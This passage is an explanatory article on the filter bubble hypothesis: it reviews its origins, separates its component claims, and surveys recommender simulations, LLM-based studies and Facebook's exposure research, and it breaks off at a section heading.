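# The Filter Bubble Hypothesis and the Evidence from Social Media Recommender Studies

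## What the filter bubble hypothesis claims

The filter bubble hypothesis is the claim that recommendation algorithms show people more and more of what they already agree with, which narrows their view of the world and drives political camps apart. The American activist Eli Pariser named the idea in *The Filter Bubble* (2011), using Google's search results and Facebook's news feed as his main examples. People have since raised the same worry about YouTube, Instagram, TikTok and Twitter (now X). Computer scientists, social scientists, psychologists and a few physicists have tried to test the hypothesis.

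Studies of filter bubbles on social media have produced conflicting findings, partly because platforms differ and keep changing their algorithms, and partly because the term "filter bubble" has several meanings. Someone who complains that TikTok keeps its users in a bubble may mean that the app favours videos they agree with, that they see less variety than they otherwise would, that the slant gets worse the longer they watch, or that watching has changed their politics. Any of these claims could be true while the others are false.

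### How a recommender builds a feed

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for a user, usually by predicting what the user will engage with. Engagement means any reaction the platform can record immediately, such as a click, like, reply, share, or time spent watching. Companies have larger goals, including advertising revenue and user retention. But *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023), an essay by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan for the Knight First Amendment Institute, points out that there is no good way to connect those goals to the choice of one post at one moment. Engagement provides feedback on every post, so nearly all social media recommenders rank by it.

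The process is a loop, and it starts with a set of candidates. X published the source code of its "For You" feed on 20 January 2026, as PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) reported. According to the description that X supplies with the code, in its version of May 2026, the candidates come from two places: the accounts a user follows, and a worldwide pool of posts from everyone else. A model then estimates, for each candidate, how probable it is that this user will engage with it in various ways. The system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

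score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(reply) + w₃ × P(share) + …

The platform puts the posts with the highest scores at the top. In an invented example, a like has a weight of 1 and a reply a weight of 10. A post with a 20% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply scores 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3. Another post with a 5% chance of a like and a 4% chance of a reply scores 0.05 + 0.4 = 0.45, so it comes first. The platform records what the user then does and uses those records in the next round of predictions. The software also uses other people's reactions to predict what a given user will want. This technique is called collaborative filtering, and Pariser traces it to an email program built at the Xerox research centre in Palo Alto in 1990.

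Platforms calculate the score from different signals. As of 2023, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute, Facebook used a weighted average of likes, reactions, reshares and comments, while YouTube used expected watch time. YouTube had ranked videos by click rate until 2012, but changed because clickbait thumbnails had become widespread. TikTok appeared to combine likes, comments and play time, with a strong bonus for videos that people watch to the end.

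The usual alternative to engagement ranking is a chronological feed, which shows posts from followed accounts, newest first. The order matters even when a platform shows only followed accounts, because most people never reach the bottom of their feed. Instagram reported that in 2016 its users saw 30% of the posts in their feeds.

A score of this kind doesn't refer to politics, so a ranked feed will lean towards congenial content (content that matches the user's political side) only if the user, or people who behave like the user, react more often to congenial posts and the model learns this pattern. If a user often argues with opponents, the model would probably predict replies to cross-cutting content (content from the other side), and the weights in the example above would move those posts to the top. Whether engagement ranking produces a filter bubble therefore depends on how people react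 to what they see.

### From the Daily Me to the filter bubble

The personal newspaper was first presented as a benefit to readers. In *Being Digital*, Negroponte (1995), a co-founder of the MIT Media Lab, imagined a software agent that would read every newswire and newspaper, catch every broadcast, and print a summary "in an edition of one". He called this the Daily Me, and suggested that a reader might pay the *Boston Globe* more for ten well-chosen pages than for a hundred. He also saw a drawback, which was that the same reader might want surprises on a Sunday afternoon, and for that he proposed a Daily Us. His solution was to let readers set the level of personalisation with a knob and the political slant of the stories, from left to right, with a slider.

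In *Democracy and the Internet*, Sunstein (2001) was concerned with the filtering that readers do themselves. He argued that free expression in a mixed society requires people to come across topics and opinions they would not have chosen in advance, and most citizens to have some experiences in common. Newspapers and the evening news had provided both, more or less by accident, much as a city street exposes pedestrians to protests they did not seek out. Services that let customers filter everything would take this away. Most of Sunstein's examples were tools that people set up for themselves, such as Zatso.com, where viewers chose the topics for a personal newscast. The TiVo television recorder also learned its owner's tastes and suggested programmes, which makes it closer to later recommender systems. Sunstein's *Republic.com* (2001) discussed the same questions at book length.

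Sunstein also gave a reason why such filtering might change opinions as well as reading habits. In group polarisation, people who already lean one way talk to one another and end up leaning further that way. They hear mostly arguments for their own side, and they adjust their views to look good to the rest of the group. Harvard Magazine's *The Internet*, a report of a talk by Sunstein, gives an example from American courts, where the gap between the votes of Democratic and Republican appointees was 10% on mixed panels and 30% on panels drawn from a single party. This evidence is about people who deliberate together, so it doesn't automatically apply to someone who scrolls through a feed alone.

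Pariser attributed the filtering to software rather than to readers. In December 2009 Google announced that it would personalise search for everyone, using 57 signals such as location, browser and earlier searches. In the spring of 2010, during the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, Pariser asked two friends to search for "BP". One got investment information and the other got news, including links about the spill. He had also deliberately befriended conservatives on Facebook, and he noticed that their links had disappeared from his feed. He concluded that Facebook had tracked his clicks and dropped those links because he clicked more often on links from his progressive friends.

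The two stories are not equally good evidence. Both friends in the BP story were educated, left-leaning women from the American Northeast, so political differences are very unlikely to explain why their results differed. The difference suggests that Google personalised its results, though results can also vary with the time of the search or the server that handled it. Pariser argued that if two such similar people got such different results, an elderly Republican in Texas would get results that differed even more. This was a guess, and he had no results from such a person to support it. The Facebook story is closer to the hypothesis, but it describes only one man's feed, he couldn't see how it was ranked, and by his own account his clicks had trained it.

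Pariser defined the filter bubble as "a unique universe of information for each of us", created by engines that predict what a person will do and want next. He granted that people had always picked media to suit themselves, but he thought three things were new. Each user is alone in the bubble, whereas even a golf channel has other viewers. The bubble is invisible, since Google doesn't tell users what it has assumed about them. Users also don't choose to enter it, whereas viewers choose to watch Fox News. He also described a feedback loop, the "you loop". For example, a man looks up an old college girlfriend out of mild curiosity, Facebook shows him more of her, he clicks on the photographs of her children, and his feed is full of updates about her for months.

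Pariser's book raises several worries, which sometimes predict different kinds of feed. The first is that filters feed people their own ideas and amplify confirmation bias, the tendency to believe what fits existing views. The second is that filters prevent discoveries that come from combining fields. Someone who knows both cooking and physics may invent the non-stick pan, but a shop that has classified a customer as a cookbook buyer is unlikely to show her a book on metallurgy. The third is that attention-grabbing content crowds out important news. Pariser expected sex, gossip, violence and celebrity to enter the bubble most easily, and a headline about deaths in Darfur to lose out because nobody likes to press "Like" on it. A feed full of celebrity gossip would confirm this third worry even if it had no political slant. A feed full of outrageous remarks by the other party would grab attention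 while exposing users to the other side, which is nearly the opposite of flattering their opinions. Most research on social media tests the first worry, and its results provide little evidence about the others.

### Four terms and one user

In public debate, people conflate the terms selective exposure, echo chamber, filter bubble and rabbit hole. The example of Maria, an imaginary nurse in Ohio who votes Democratic, helps to distinguish them.

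Selective exposure is people's tendency to choose content that agrees with them. For example, a liberal might open a liberal newspaper's website every morning and never open a conservative one, without any recommender influencing her choice.

Maria also belongs to a message group of forty local Democrats, where messages appear in the order people send them. The group is an echo chamber because its members mostly hear from one another. A group can be an echo chamber with or without an algorithm.

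Maria follows twenty liberal and twenty conservative accounts on a social media app because she wants to know what both sides think. But she likes the liberal posts more often, so the recommender ranks them higher. She stops after thirty posts and never reaches the conservative ones. She is now in a filter bubble, a narrowed, congenial set of content that a personalising algorithm selects for a user. She didn't ask for it and may not know about it.

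A rabbit hole is a sequence of recommendations that grows more extreme as the user follows it. For example, Maria might watch a video about understaffed hospitals and then be recommended one that blames insurance companies, one that calls for their directors to be imprisoned, and finally one that calls for violence against them. A filter bubble doesn't have to become more extreme. Maria's feed could consist of moderate Democratic posts for ten years and still be a filter bubble.

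Albert, Leysen and colleagues, in *Are We Studying the Same Filter Bubble?* (2026), distinguish filter bubbles from selective exposure and echo chambers mainly by cause. Selective exposure and echo chambers come chiefly from users, whose preferences and mental habits lead them back to the same content or the same people, while filter bubbles come chiefly from the recommender. They connect this with an older distinction, by Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues, between personalisation that users choose for themselves and personalisation that an algorithm chooses for them in advance.

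The distinction between a user's choices and the algorithm's is clear in theory but hard to draw in practice, because Maria's own likes trained the ranking that hides the conservative posts. Narayanan makes a similar point about rabbit holes in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay. He thinks they arise from YouTube's algorithm and its users together, and that people who blame only one or the other are wrong. He may well be right, but researchers can still find out what Maria would see if the ranking changed and she did not.

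Answering this question requires a benchmark to compare Maria's feed with because, as Pariser pointed out, nobody can tell how biased a sample is by looking only at the sample. The benchmark might be an even mix of left and right, a chronological feed, or what Maria chooses for herself. Different benchmarks can lead to opposite answers about the same feed.

### The four component claims

The hypothesis, in the form most people have in mind, combines four claims:

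1. The algorithm favours congenial content.
2. The user sees less variety than without the algorithm.
3. The slant grows with use.
4. The exposure changes opinions.

The claim that the algorithm favours congenial content means that, given the same pool of posts, it ranks those from the user's political side higher than a neutral rule would. It would count against the claim if accounts with opposite political histories received the same mix of posts, or if the congenial share of a feed stayed the same or rose when researchers replaced the algorithmic ranking with a chronological one.

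A recommender can favour a user's side without reducing the variety of her feed. Suppose Maria had followed only liberal accounts, so that her chronological feed was 100% liberal. The recommender adds posts from accounts she doesn't follow, drawn from a pool that is half liberal and half conservative. If 80% of the added posts are liberal, the recommender favours congenial content, since a random draw would give 50%. But her feed now contains some conservative posts. A recommender can also reduce variety without favouring any party, for example by showing her little except baking because she likes it. A feed at least as varied as the one the same user would have had without the recommender would count against the second claim, that recommenders reduce variety.

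The hypothesis claims that the congenial share of a feed grows with use, so testing it requires measuring the feed more than once. A feed that is 70% congenial after a month may have been 70% congenial on the second day. A share that jumps at the start and then stays level would be evidence against the claim, and a falling share would be stronger evidence against it. A rising share isn't conclusive, because Maria may have become more partisan for another reason, such as an election, with the recommender adjusting afterwards. To show that the loop causes the growth, researchers have to hold her behaviour fixed or compare her with similar people whose feeds have no such loop.

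The hypothesis matters politically mainly because of its claim about opinions. Opinion can mean a position on an issue or affective polarisation, the gap between warmth towards one's own party and warmth towards the other. Pariser relied here on older psychology experiments. In one from 1982, the political scientist Shanto Iyengar had New Haven residents watch television news for six days, with broadcasts altered to include extra stories on a chosen subject. Among those who saw more about pollution, the issue rose from fifth to second in importance out of six. So repeated exposure can change what people care about. But the broadcasts were not personalised or chosen by the viewers, and a change in priorities is different from a shift to the left or right.

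An experiment would count against the fourth claim if it made people's feeds clearly more or less congenial and their opinions didn't change. But finding no effect over a few weeks wouldn't rule out a slow effect over years. An experiment on individuals may also miss what happens when a whole society uses the same kind of feed, because the control group lives in that society too.

Evidence for one claim is therefore not evidence for the next. Researchers may find from a log that a recommender favours liberal posts for liberals, but they can't tell from it whether those users would have read anything else or whether the recommender changed their minds. Evidence for a later claim doesn't establish the earlier ones either. If a feed did make people more hostile to the other party, the cause might be the worst posts from that party. Those posts are cross-cutting, so the fourth claim would fail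 in its usual form even though the feed had done harm. It is a similar mistake to reject the whole hypothesis because one experiment found no change in attitudes, since the feed may still have been narrow.

### Three bubbles in forty studies

Albert and colleagues set out to document how far researchers have mixed up these claims. They searched four databases for papers from 2011 to the end of 2024 that used the words "filter bubble" together with terms for personalisation. The search produced 961 records, of which 116 remained after they removed duplicates and screened for relevance. They then coded 40 of these studies in four rounds of ten, recording where each study's researchers had looked for the bubble and what those researchers thought had caused it. They stopped when new papers no longer added anything to the coding scheme. As a check, another team member applied the finished scheme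 to seven newer papers, and it needed no changes.

They found that the name covers three different things. In studies of one, the "algorithmic exposure bubble", researchers examine what the recommender shows the user. The model example is a 2023 study by Michiels and colleagues, which measured how varied the recommendations on two news websites were in topic and politics. Such studies can provide evidence on the first two component claims, that recommenders favour congenial content and that they reduce variety, if they have a suitable benchmark. They can also provide evidence on growth if they track the recommendations over time.

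Researchers who study the "user-behavior-narrowing bubble" look instead at what people click, watch or buy. Anwar and colleagues (2024), for example, simulated users with different habits and measured the variety of what they consumed, both within each user's consumption and between users. This approach fits the claim about variety, but it measures what users choose, and a user who is offered a wide range can still pick a narrow one. Selective exposure would also produce narrow consumption, so narrow consumption alone doesn't show that the algorithm is responsible.

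The "preference-reinforcement bubble" concerns what users want or believe. Gausen and colleagues (2022) modelled four algorithms with different objectives and tracked how users' preferences developed under each. Studies of this type are relevant to whether a bubble grows with use and, when the preference is political, whether opinions change. But a preference can also be a taste in films, and someone whose taste in films has narrowed has not been polarised. Albert and colleagues place this type closest to Pariser's worry about confirmation bias. It is also the type that people most easily confuse with an echo chamber.

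All the preference studies in Albert and colleagues' sample model repeated exchanges between user and recommender, but other studies often do not. The review lists sixteen that model only a single exchange, such as one search query and one page of results, so they cannot detect a slant that grows over time. Albert and colleagues also criticise the field for focusing too narrowly on the algorithm. Few studies examine the interface, the stock of available items, or the editors and companies that intervene, although any of these could narrow what a user sees.

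The analysis maps concepts, and its sample can't show how common each type is because the team deliberately chose later papers to fill gaps in the scheme. The team also excluded studies that mainly examined the consequences of a presumed filter bubble. That rule could easily exclude an experiment that alters people's feeds and then asks about their politics, so much of the best evidence on whether feeds change people's opinions may come from studies that weren't designed to find a filter bubble.

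## Models of how a recommender could narrow what people see

A recommender can make a feed steadily more one-sided without any change in what the user likes. Suppose Maria's feed starts with 50 liberal and 50 conservative posts, and she clicks on a liberal post with probability 0.6 and on a conservative one with probability 0.4. On average she clicks on 30 liberal posts and 20 conservative ones, so 60% of her clicks are liberal. The recommender then fills her next feed in proportion to her clicks. She sees 60 liberal posts and 40 conservative ones, clicks on 36 and 16, and gets a third feed that is 69% liberal. If s is the congenial share of one feed, the share of the next is

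s′ = 0.6s / (0.6s + 0.4(1 − s))

Each round multiplies the ratio of liberal to conservative posts by 1.5, so the liberal share approaches 100%. Maria clicked on 60% of the liberal posts and 40% of the conservative ones in both rounds, but the recommender counted her clicks and failed to adjust for how many posts of each kind it had shown her. If it filled the feed in proportion to her click rates instead, the liberal share would go to 60% and stay there. If it kept counting clicks but drew 20% of every feed evenly from both sides, the share would settle near 76%.

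| How the recommender fills the next feed | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to clicks | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| The same, with 20% drawn evenly | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| In proportion to click rates | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The gradual growth depends on the recommender filling the feed in proportion to some quantity. A recommender that sorted posts only by predicted clicks would rank every liberal post (click rate 0.6) above every conservative one (0.4). If enough liberal posts were available, Maria's feed would become entirely liberal as soon as the software had learned the two rates.

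### Clicks that the ranking caused

People also click on items because they are listed first. In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) simulated what happens when a recommender learns from such clicks. Their 100 simulated users have fixed tastes, and each chooses one new item per round. A user's choice depends on how much she expects to like an item and how high it is in the list. The tenth item has to appeal to her about six times as much as the first before she will choose it.

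One simulation study tested four common kinds of recommender, which ranked items by overall popularity, by their attributes, by the choices of a user's friends, or by patterns in everyone's past choices. It compared them with a random order and an ideal recommender that knew each user's true tastes, measuring how much each user's consumption overlapped with that of the most similar other user. When the recommenders were trained only once, the overlap rose a little above the ideal recommender's level and then fell back. When they were retrained every round, the overlap rose above that level for all four and kept growing, without making users any better off. The users who got the least value generally had the most excess overlap.

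This result only partly fits the filter bubble hypothesis. It confirms that a feedback loop can narrow behaviour while tastes stay fixed. But all four recommenders also made randomly paired users behave more alike, and the popularity ranking did so most. Pariser feared that everyone would end up in a separate information universe, and a recommender that recommends the same items to everyone does roughly the opposite.

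### Tastes that move with the feed

*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) presents a model in which the user's tastes also change. The user has an interest score for each item, which can be positive or negative. The chance of a click is 50% when the score is 0, 73% when it is 1 and 27% when it is −1. A click raises the score by a small step, and seeing the item without clicking lowers it by the same step. With a step of 0.01, a score of 1 rises by about 0.005 on average each time the user sees the item, and a score of −1 falls by the same amount. Repeated showings therefore tend to turn mild likes and dislikes into strong ones.

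Jiang and colleagues call a user's interest in an item degenerate if it moves arbitrarily far from where it began. They prove that, under mild conditions, this is certain to happen if the recommender keeps showing the item forever, each change in interest is limited in size, and interest tends to rise when it is high and fall when it is low. The recommender can prevent this only by ceasing to show the item, but it affects how quickly it happens.

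One simulation compared how quickly a user's interests drifted to extremes under five recommenders, each of which chose five items out of 100 at every step for 5,000 steps. Four of them soon narrowed their recommendations to the five items whose appeal grew most with exposure. The fifth chose at random, and even then the user's interests slowly drifted to extremes. A recommender with perfect knowledge of the user's current interests caused faster drift than two that had to learn them by trial and error. Adding a little randomness to the perfect recommender sped up the drift, because it uncovered items that the user could become keener on, but adding more slowed it. The best remedy found was to keep exploring at random while adding new items at a steady rate, which stopped the drift for three of the five recommenders.

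The outcome depends on how interest responds to exposure. Jiang and colleagues also analyse a simpler version in which the next score is (1 + k) times the current one, plus a constant b. If k is positive, the score generally grows without limit. If k lies between −2 and 0, it settles at −b/k whatever the recommender does. A user who tires of a subject after seeing a lot of it would be closer to the second case. We can't learn from the theorem which kind of user is typical, because nobody can observe an interest score directly. Jiang and colleagues name this as a main limitation of their work.

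### Narrowing without a recommender

Users can narrow their own consumption even without a recommender. In *Deconstructing the Filter Bubble*, Aridor, Gonçalves and Sikdar (2019) start from the fact that people don't know how much they will like something until they try it, and that trying it also tells them about similar things. In their example, four items form a ring, with item 0 next to items 1 and 3 and opposite item 2. The user expects a value of zero from each, then tries item 0 and finds it is worth 0.5 to her. If she believes that the values of neighbouring items have a correlation of 0.5, she now expects 0.25 from items 1 and 3 but only 0.125 from item 2, so she picks item 1 or 3 next.

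If item 0 disappoints her, with a value of −0.5, she expects −0.25 from its neighbours and −0.125 from item 2, on the opposite side of the ring. Item 2 therefore has the higher expected value, but she is less uncertain about the neighbours and will choose one of them if she dislikes risk enough. For example, someone who has just watched a dull police drama may watch another because she can better predict what it will be like.

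Aridor and colleagues simulated users who each made 20 choices from 200 items. Without recommendations, consecutive choices tended to become more similar over time. Recommendations told users how much people in general valued each item, which made each user's choices more varied. They also led different users to the same items, so users became more alike. If the values of similar items were unrelated, recommendations didn't affect variety. The model could explain why a 2014 study by Nguyen and colleagues found that film viewers narrowed their choices even when they didn't follow recommendations. Among simulated users who had no recommendations and didn't mind risk, those with the least varied choices tended to be the most satisfied, because they had found something they liked and stayed near it.

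However, the recommender in this model is unusually helpful because it has information on how much people value each item and passes it on. A recommender trained on clicks might instead send users more of what they had clicked on before. *Filter Bubble or Homogenization?* (2024) simulated such recommenders, with less encouraging results. Recommendations based on past behaviour mainly changed how much users differed from one another and had no significant effect on the variety of what each user consumed.

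Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026), in *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, began with real purchases on Amazon and listening histories from the music service Last.fm. They varied how often simulated users followed recommendations, from never to always, and retrained the recommenders every month for two simulated years. By the end, the Last.fm users who relied more on recommendations had spread their listening more evenly than those who relied less, while the differences on Amazon were small. But consumption became less even over time in every condition, including the one where nobody followed recommendations.

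Barlacchi and colleagues seem to go too far in concluding that the apparent gain in variety is illusory. Their users' choices would have narrowed anyway, probably because 40% of the items they could pick for themselves came from their own past favourites. On Last.fm, users who followed recommendations still ended up with more varied listening than those who never did.

### Recommenders built on language models

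Most of these models describe older recommenders, which give each item a score. Some newer generative recommenders represent each item as a short series of codes and produce a recommendation one code at a time, much as a language model produces a sentence. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?*, compared two generative recommenders with two traditional ones. They used a language model to simulate about 5,000 buyers of office products and about 20,000 buyers of toys and games. In each of 15 rounds, every simulated buyer chose one of five recommended items, and the researchers then retrained the recommender.

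The range of product categories shrank in most cases, though generally more slowly with the generative recommenders. For office products, the average overlap between two buyers' recommendations (1 means identical lists) ended at 0.22 and 0.14 with the traditional systems and at 0.11 and 0.06 with the generative ones. So the generative recommenders seem to weaken the feedback loop without removing it. But the buyers always had to take one of the five items, and the experiment had no condition without a recommender, so it can't show how much of the narrowing came from the software and how much from the buyers.

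A second study, *LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems* (Ghasemian, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026), dealt with politics. It used YouTube viewing histories that Nielsen, a media measurement company, had collected from US adults between October 2021 and December 2022, and concentrated on right-leaning histories. For each stretch of viewing, the researchers had 30 videos that YouTube had recommended to an automated account with the same history, and they asked three language models to reorder them to suit the viewer. In YouTube's own order, a politically congenial video was as likely to rank above another video as below it. The language models ranked the congenial video higher in 59% to 71% of such pairs. When the researchers added an instruction to broaden the range of views and demote extreme material, this figure fell by 13 to 24 percentage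 points.

The experiment involved no feedback loop, because nobody clicked on anything and the models ranked each list once. Matching videos to a viewer's history was enough to favour her side. A simple measure of textual similarity favoured videos that suited her side to much the same degree (69%), so language models weren't essential either. A new recommender could therefore slant its rankings from the start, before any feedback loop has had time to work, but its instructions could largely prevent this.

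### A platform populated by language models

A social network can split along party lines even if the platform personalises nothing. In *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) built a small platform with 500 users, each a language model playing a person from a large American election survey. At each of 10,000 steps, the program picked a user, who could write a post about a news headline, repost something or follow someone. Users saw ten posts at a time, five from accounts they followed and five from other accounts. For the latter, the program favoured posts with many reposts.

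On average over five runs, about 92% of the follow links connected users on the same political side. A tenth of the users held at least three quarters of all followers, and strong partisans had slightly more followers than moderates. Repost counts helped select half of every feed, so Larooij and Törnberg are not quite accurate when they write that all this arose in the absence of recommendation algorithms. But this selection took no account of the user's own tastes, and the partisan split was no weaker when the newest posts replaced it, so the echo chamber did not depend on a filter bubble.

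They tried six fixes, in deliberately extreme forms:

- Showing the newest posts from unfollowed accounts made attention much more equal. The most popular user had 56 followers on average instead of 203. But it also strengthened the link between partisanship and influence.
- Favouring posts with few reposts made attention somewhat more equal and had no measurable effect on the partisan split.
- Showing more posts from the other side changed little, because users went on engaging with their own.
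- Favouring posts that scored highly for empathy and reasoning reduced the links within a political side from 92% to 87%, but concentrated attention on fewer posts.
- Hiding follower and repost counts had almost no effect on the structure of the network.
- Hiding biographies from users who were deciding whom to follow had almost none either.

Language models may not behave like people. A model playing a Republican may follow other Republicans far more reliably than a real one, who also follows accounts for reasons other than politics, such as family or sports. If so, the 92% figure partly reflects a stereotype. Larooij and Törnberg got the same general pattern with two other language models, so the pattern is unlikely to be a quirk of one model, but all three could share the same stereotype. They acknowledge that such simulations are hard to check against real data, and they present their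 findings as a starting point.

Other researchers share this concern. In *Don't Trust Generative Agents to Mimic Communication on Social Networks*, Münker, Schwager and Rettinger (2025) tested several ways of imitating real X users in English and German. They concluded that researchers should check such simulations against real behaviour in the setting they are meant to represent. According to *Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs* (2026), many studies check only whether the output looks plausible or matches overall statistics, but neither check shows that a simulated person acts like the real one.

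There is some evidence on the other side. Li, Wertz and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*, added news posts to the feeds of nearly 14,000 simulated users. Engagement with news rose, as it had in an earlier experiment with human subjects, and by a similar amount relative to the extra news shown. Two added news posts also drew about seven times as much engagement near the top of the feed as in random positions, but there was no human result to compare this with. The simulated users received all 40 posts in a single prompt and didn't have to scroll, so position could affect a person with a phone quite differently. Even a good match on news reading wouldn't show whether simulated partisans choose whom to follow as real ones do.

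### Why the models can't give a size

These models can show that a mechanism is possible and under what conditions it works. A feedback loop can narrow a feed if the recommender treats clicks as evidence of taste alone, and it can push tastes to extremes if exposure increases interest faster than boredom reduces it. Simulated users can also form partisan clusters without personalised ranking.

These models can't show how large any of these effects is on a real platform, because the results depend heavily on numbers the modeller chooses. If Maria clicks on liberal posts with probability 0.52 and conservative ones with probability 0.48, her feed is 60% liberal after five rounds instead of 88%. With the same probabilities and a fifth of the feed drawn evenly from both sides, it settles near 58% instead of 76%. The formula also doesn't specify whether a round lasts an hour or a month. Researchers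 have to measure real feeds to find out how far they drift, as they have done with automated accounts on YouTube, TikTok and X.

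## Platform logs and browsing records

Facebook's logs show which links a user's friends share, which of those links appear on the user's screen, and which the user clicks, so its researchers can calculate how much news from the other political side disappears at each step. Researchers outside the company rarely have these logs. They often use a browsing panel instead, a group of volunteers who agree to have their web visits recorded over months.

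### Facebook in 2014

The first large test was *Exposure to ideologically diverse news and opinion on Facebook* (2015), by three Facebook employees, Bakshy, Messing and Adamic. From July 2014 to January 2015, they studied 10.1 million American adults who stated their political views in their profiles. They used software to identify hard news, such as stories on politics and world affairs, and kept 226,000 links that at least 20 users with stated views had shared. Friends' shares gave the users they studied 3.8 billion chances to see such a story. The stories appeared on their screens 903 million times, about a quarter of those chances, and the users clicked on about 7% of what they saw.

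Each story's political score was the average political position of the people who shared it. Links to Fox News averaged +0.80, on the conservative side, and links to the Huffington Post averaged −0.65. A neutral report about gun ownership could therefore count as conservative if mostly conservatives shared it.

The table gives the cross-cutting share of hard news at each step. The first two rows come from the article and the last two from a blog post by the same authors, *Exposure to Diverse Information on Facebook* (2015), which puts the share among friends' posts one percentage point lower than the article does.

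| Hard news | Liberals | Conservatives |
|---|---|---|
| Shared by Facebook users in general | 45% | 40% |
| Shared by the user's friends | 24% | 35% |
| Seen in the user's feed | 22% | 33% |
| Clicked by the user | 20% | 29% |

Who users' friends were reduced their exposure to cross-cutting stories the most, especially for liberals. To measure the effect of ranking, Bakshy and colleagues compared users' chances of seeing cross-cutting and congenial stories that friends had shared. The chance of seeing a cross-cutting story was 8% lower for liberals and 5% lower for conservatives. A liberal who saw 25% of the congenial stories from friends, for example, would see 23% of the cross-cutting ones. Among stories that users had seen, and after adjusting for each story's position in the feed, conservatives were 17% less likely to click on a cross-cutting story than on a congenial one, and liberals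 were 6% less likely.

Bakshy and colleagues concluded that individual choices limited exposure to challenging news more than algorithms did. This was true of conservatives, but for liberals, ranking reduced exposure more (8%) than their choices about what to click did (6%). Both groups still saw some challenging news. Among users whose friends had shared at least one story from each side, 96% saw a story from the opposing side and 54% clicked on one.

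### Objections to the Facebook study

In the Social Media Collective's *The Facebook “It’s Not Our Fault” Study* (2015), the communication scholar Christian Sandvig argued that it made no sense to ask whether ranking or clicking mattered more, because users can choose only from what the algorithm has already let through. He compared the two to mining and smoking, which both harm coal miners who smoke, though neither excuses the other. He read the results as showing that ranking modestly added to the one-sidedness produced by users' own choices. The percentages support this reading, since ranking and clicking each removed some cross-cutting news.

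A story's position in the feed also affects whether users click on it. According to Sandvig's account of the study's appendix, a link at the top of the feed was about 10–15% more likely to get a click than the same link in 40th place. Bakshy and colleagues removed this effect from their estimate of users' choices. But their estimate for ranking counts only whether a story appeared on the screen, not how high it was. If Facebook tended to place cross-cutting stories lower, the clicks those stories lost because of their position are missing from both estimates.

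Critics also attacked the sample. Only 9% of users stated their politics in their profiles, and the researchers could interpret 46% of those statements, which leaves about 4% of users. Sandvig argued that people who advertise their politics probably treat political news differently from everyone else. Hargittai (2015) complained in *Why doesn’t Science publish important methods info prominently?* that the article gave this problem far too little prominence.

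Bakshy and colleagues replied in *Ideologically diverse news, an agenda for future research* (2015) that they had chosen these users on purpose, because many worries about filter bubbles concern politically engaged people. They put their sample at 25% of active American adults on Facebook. The two percentages seem to have different denominators. If 10.1 million people are 25% of a group, the group has about 40 million members, and it presumably leaves out anyone who rarely logged in or never interacted with hard news. Bakshy and colleagues accepted that the results might not apply to other people. In a preliminary analysis, users with weaker political leanings had more cross-cutting news at every step, so an ordinary user's feed was probably more mixed than the table suggests, though ranking could still have removed more or less cross-cutting news from it.

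The benchmark also favors Facebook because it compares the feed with what friends shared. If Facebook influenced who those friends were, the comparison counts that influence as the user's own choice. Messing, who left the company in 2020, accepted in *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'* (2023) that the conclusion about individual choices had ignored friend recommendations and interface design.

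### Facebook during the 2020 election

*Asymmetric Ideological Segregation in Exposure to Political News on Facebook* (González-Bailón et al., 2023) followed the same steps for 208 million American users around the 2020 election. Academics led the study with researchers at Meta, Facebook's parent company. It included links from pages and groups, whereas the earlier study covered only links from friends.

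They measured segregation with an index from 0 to 1, based on earlier work by the economists Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro. For each link, researchers find the conservative share of its audience. They average this share over the links that conservatives saw, do the same for liberals, and subtract:

segregation = average for conservatives − average for liberals

The index is 0 if both sides see the same links equally often, and 1 if no link reaches both sides. Suppose 100 liberals and 100 conservatives each see one of two YouTube videos. One video reaches 80 liberals and 20 conservatives, and the other reaches 20 liberals and 80 conservatives. The average conservative sees a video with a 68% conservative audience, and the average liberal sees one with a 32% conservative audience, so the index is 0.36. But if the researchers treat YouTube as a single source, its audience is half conservative,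 both averages are 50%, and the index is 0.

When González-Bailón and colleagues grouped links by website, segregation was higher among the links that appeared in feeds than among the links users could have seen. They concluded that ranking increased segregation. Messing objected in a letter to *Science*, *Are algorithmic bias claims supported?* (2023), that their analysis of individual links showed no meaningful overall increase.

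The increase in the website-level index could be an artefact. If Facebook's ranking demoted links to sites with mixed audiences, such as YouTube and Reddit, a larger share of the links in feeds would lead to sites with one-sided audiences, such as Fox News. The index would then rise even if the audience of the average link was no more one-sided than before. Messing suggests this as one possible explanation but hasn't tested it.

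In a reply printed with the letter, González-Bailón and Lazer argued that the overall figure hides opposite effects. Ranking increased segregation for links from friends and pages but greatly reduced it for links from groups. They couldn't explain the difference. They also pointed to a separate measure of how far the audiences of links cluster at the two political extremes. This clustering increased after ranking, whether they counted by link or by website, and the cluster of links with a uniformly conservative audience grew.

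Messing seems right that ranking didn't increase segregation overall, and González-Bailón and Lazer seem right that it had real effects in parts of Facebook. The increase for friends' links also agrees with the small effect found in 2014. Messing also cited a related experiment in which users with ranked feeds saw less like-minded political content than users with chronological feeds. But that experiment compared ranked feeds with chronological ones, not with everything users could have seen.

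The effect of ranking on conservatives' feeds may have changed direction since 2014. Messing reads the 2020 data as showing that ranking made both sides' feeds more liberal, so conservatives saw more liberal content than their friends had shared. He suspects that Facebook removed or demoted conservative posts more often for breaking or nearly breaking its rules. If so, a policy that ignored users' politics made liberals' feeds match their views more closely and conservatives' feeds less closely.

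### Slant within a single outlet

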